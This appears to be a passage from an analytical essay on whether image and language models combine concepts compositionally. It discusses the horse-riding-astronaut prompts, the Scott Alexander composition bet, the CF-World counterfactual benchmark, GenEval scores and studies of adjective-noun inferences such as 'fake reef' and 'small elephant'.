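The parrot result is more useful because the question referred to the parrot only as an "animal". To give the usual count for a parrot, the model has to recognise the bird, or at least a broader kind it belongs to, despite the altered part. A wrong count can therefore be evidence that the model has a signal identifying the kind of thing in the picture.

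That signal could be either a separate rabbit label or a sum of attributes. If it is a sum of fifty equal attributes, changing the ears lowers the rabbit reading only to 0.96, as overwriting one attribute did for the elephant, so a circuit that outputs "two ears" in response to rabbits would still do so. If it is a separate label, the reading would stay at 1 and the circuit would also output "two ears".

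A correct count is even weaker evidence, because the model may have counted the ears without recognising the rabbit. Blurring the rest of the animal made the models more accurate. A better test would ask the model to name the animal as well as count its ears. Even then, a model could answer both questions correctly if it represented the rabbit only as a sum of attributes, with the number of ears changed.

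Any patch of a blue strawberry contains the colour, whereas counting a rabbit's ears requires finding each one and distinguishing it from the others. The contrast between colours and counts therefore does not show that networks represent colour more separately from the strawberry than ears from the rabbit, either.

### The horse and the astronaut

To draw a four-eared rabbit, a model must at least include both the rabbit and the ears. The public argument over whether image generators could draw such things began in 2022 with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. Both could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Horse rides astronaut* (2022) that Imagen failed when asked for a horse riding an astronaut.

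Others suggested that the training pictures were to blame, or that the system had enough common sense to reject the idea. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by rewording the prompt. Marcus concluded that the system could draw the picture but didn't understand the original sentence.

Marcus was right that drawing the scene wasn't the obstacle, but his conclusion that the system didn't understand the sentence goes a little beyond the evidence. Imagen may have represented the prompt as something close to a bag of concepts (a horse, an astronaut and riding) and drawn the most likely arrangement. Or it may have encoded who was riding whom, but the usual arrangement overrode this, and the new wording weakened that effect. Marcus also had no access to Imagen and relied on examples that others had published.

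### A bet on composed pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear soon. In June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would master composition by June 2025. They chose five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a woman with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if a model drew at least three of the five scenes correctly within ten attempts at each.

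These prompts test binding and unusual attributes together. The early pictures included the right things, but they often showed the lipstick on the astronaut, the more plausible wearer, instead of on the fox.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory that September based on pictures from Imagen. Readers objected, and professional evaluators at the data company Surge accepted only one of the five scenes. Alexander gave the later scores in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

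| Date | Model | Scenes right | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Gwern, the judge both sides had agreed on, accepted that Alexander had won. The rule was lenient, since a model that drew a scene correctly one time in ten would have had a 65% chance of passing the test for that scene. But GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try.

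It still failed on a harder prompt, in which a fox wearing lipstick holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on its shoulder. Alexander thinks this failure resembles that of a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He expects models to handle such prompts by drawing part of the picture at a time and checking it against the prompt.

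Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the win showed a general ability. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He gave GPT-4o a new prompt with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

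Five known prompts are a poor sample of possible scenes, but the improvement from none correct to all five was large, and Marcus himself found GPT-4o much better than DALL-E 2 on a new prompt of the same type. His examples mostly changed the number of body parts, which models that interpret images also handle badly.

The original prompt is no longer difficult. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture made by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

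### Altered laws and rare combinations

A few famous prompts can't show how much of the problem comes from unusual content. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, built a benchmark called CF-World to measure this. (The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until Thanksgiving.) It has 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. A scenario about ice, for example, could have these:

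- *Factual*: ice in a glass of water.
- *Explicit counterfactual*: ice is denser than water, so it lies at the bottom of the glass.
- *Implicit counterfactual*: ice is denser than water, and there is some in a glass of water.

The third prompt leaves the model to work out where the ice goes. Two vision-language models scored each picture from 0 to 1 by answering questions about it. The table shows the scores that one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, gave the four closed models and the best open model.

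| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

All 14 models did worse on both kinds of counterfactual prompt. The other judge, Qwen3-VL, gave Nano Banana Pro lower counterfactual scores (0.67 and 0.59) but still ranked it first. Both judges agreed with people less on the counterfactual pictures than overall, which is a concern because vision-language models tend to overlook the kind of unusual attributes these pictures contain.

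The open model BAGEL could draw more of the altered scenes when it wrote out its reasoning first than when it went straight from prompt to picture. Its score rose from 0.29 to 0.42 on explicit prompts and from 0.15 to 0.26 on implicit ones.

Most of CF-World concerns laws of nature, which a model could misapply even if it represented every object perfectly. Lei and colleagues therefore ran two separate tests on the ten open models. In the first, they used simple symbols and asked the models to follow a rule, such as gravity pulling to the left. In the second, they asked for 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, with no rule to follow, and compared the results with those for common pairs.

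| Test | Ordinary version: range (average) | Counterfactual version: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a rule | 0.19–0.61 (0.38) | 0.07–0.53 (0.33) |
| Combining concepts | 0.92–0.99 (0.97) | 0.80–0.90 (0.85) |

The researchers conclude that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck, and the low scores in the first row support this. But the models followed ordinary rules almost as badly as altered ones. Unusualness itself lowered scores by about 0.05 in the rule test and 0.12 in the other, so rare combinations cause some difficulty of their own. Even so, a score of 0.85 means the models usually managed them.

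In a third test, descriptions replaced the names of objects or attributes in the explicit prompts. If the word "strawberry" makes models favor red, describing the fruit without naming it should make a blue one easier to draw. Scores rose in all ten models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Some of the gain may have come from the extra detail in the descriptions.

Lei and colleagues suggest that diffusion models tie usual attributes to particular words, so rewording can avoid the association, while models that handle text and pictures in one network tie those attributes to concepts. Their results hardly support this. The average gain from rewording was 0.045 for the diffusion models and 0.032 for the single-network models, and one single-network model, Show-o2, gained more than three of the four diffusion models did.

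### Scores from late 2026

Some older tests of composition have become too easy for image models. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) no longer treats GenEval, the best known, as primary evidence, because scores are near the maximum and the rankings can differ widely from people's preferences. GenEval2, a harder successor, still distinguishes between models. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (November 2026), a system that uses GPT-6 to plan its pictures scored 92.86 on GenEval but 65.43 on GenEval2, compared with 81 for GPT Image 2 on GenEval2.

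Those totals mix several skills. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports separate scores for prompts with several attributes, which come closer to measuring binding. On the official leaderboard, GPT-Image-1 scores 75.9, Nano Banana 77.9 and Qwen-Image 79.6. In the paper's own evaluation, Qwen-Image scored 91.0, and a version that receives the prompt in a new way scored 95.5. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little unless the scores come from the same evaluation.

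Even the leading models fail most of the time on prompts meant to be very hard. In *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), Nano Banana Pro did best on counterfactual instructions. It also had the highest overall score of the closed models without help, but that was only 23.9 out of 100 under strict scoring. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, and the same model scored 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts.

This is a more recent version of Neyshabur's finding with Imagen. Given a rewritten prompt, the image model could draw many scenes that it didn't draw from the original. But some of the tasks here require calculation, so the rewriter may have solved part of the problem itself, and the result doesn't show that GPT-Image-2.5 understood the original prompts.

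Image models are still much worse at changing a count than a colour. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers had an image model make pictures with one altered attribute, then checked them. They could use 120 of 135 pictures with a changed colour, but only 110 of 302 with a changed count. Some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality, but the difference matches the one in recognition, where models do much better with a blue strawberry than with a five-legged dog.

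### Fake reefs and homemade cats

With text, researchers can check more strictly whether a combination is new, because they can search a large collection of training text for it. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked language models questions such as "Is a fake reef still a reef?" The answer depends on both the adjective and the noun. People usually think that a fake watch is still a watch but that a counterfeit dollar bill isn't a dollar bill.

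The researchers used 798 adjective-noun pairs, 180 of which never appeared in a large public collection of web text. The models' training text was secret, so these 180 were probably, but not certainly, new to them. For 28 pairs, the researchers also wrote short passages that made clear whether the thing described was still an example of the noun. A fake crowd of paid actors is still a crowd, for example, while one of painted dummies probably isn't. The best models did about as well as people on these passages, and nearly all the models were as accurate on new pairs as on common ones.

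People often disagree when they have no passage for context, so Ross and colleagues compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's answers. Even the largest models matched the human spread on at most 75% of the adjective-noun pairs. The models had trouble when an adjective had an unusual effect, as in "homemade cat", which may not be a cat even though a homemade cake is a cake.

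A model might get such answers right by analogy instead of by combining the meanings of the words. If a counterfeit watch is a watch and a counterfeit purse is a purse, then a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, wrote an analogy program that stored people's answers for 279 common adjective-noun pairs and predicted the answers for a new pair from up to five similar ones.

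The score for each set of predictions is its distance from people's answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On pairs absent from the web text, the program scored 0.25 at best and Llama 3 70B scored 0.17. The program did especially badly on "homemade money" (0.81) and "tiny abundance" (0.58). Its errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's errors.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the language model probably combines meanings in at least some cases. That is plausible, but the comparison favours Llama because the program had 279 pairs to draw on, while Llama was trained on a large part of the internet and could have drawn on much better analogies.

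Even if a model combines meanings, it doesn't need a separate signal for an entity's identity to do so. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) examined embedding models, which turn a phrase into a single vector. The sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. The addition would work just as well if the vector for "ball" were itself a sum of the vectors for "round", "bouncy" and "small".

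Size is a harder case than redness because it depends on what the thing is compared with. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but it isn't a small animal. A model that only replaced "large" with "small" in its list of the elephant's attributes would wrongly infer that it is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 12 older models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on inferences of this kind in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*.

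The models scored poorly, between 33 and 43 out of 100. But five of the 12 scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get on this measure by giving the same answer to every question if "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Those models may have been biased toward one answer in the format the researchers used, regardless of what they had encoded about elephants.

Probes on the same models' activations did better than chance at every model size. Dhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models combine the words internally but don't reliably use the result. The probes may have had an easier task, though. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, so a probe could often get the answer by detecting whether the adjective was a colour or a size, without any information about cars or elephants.
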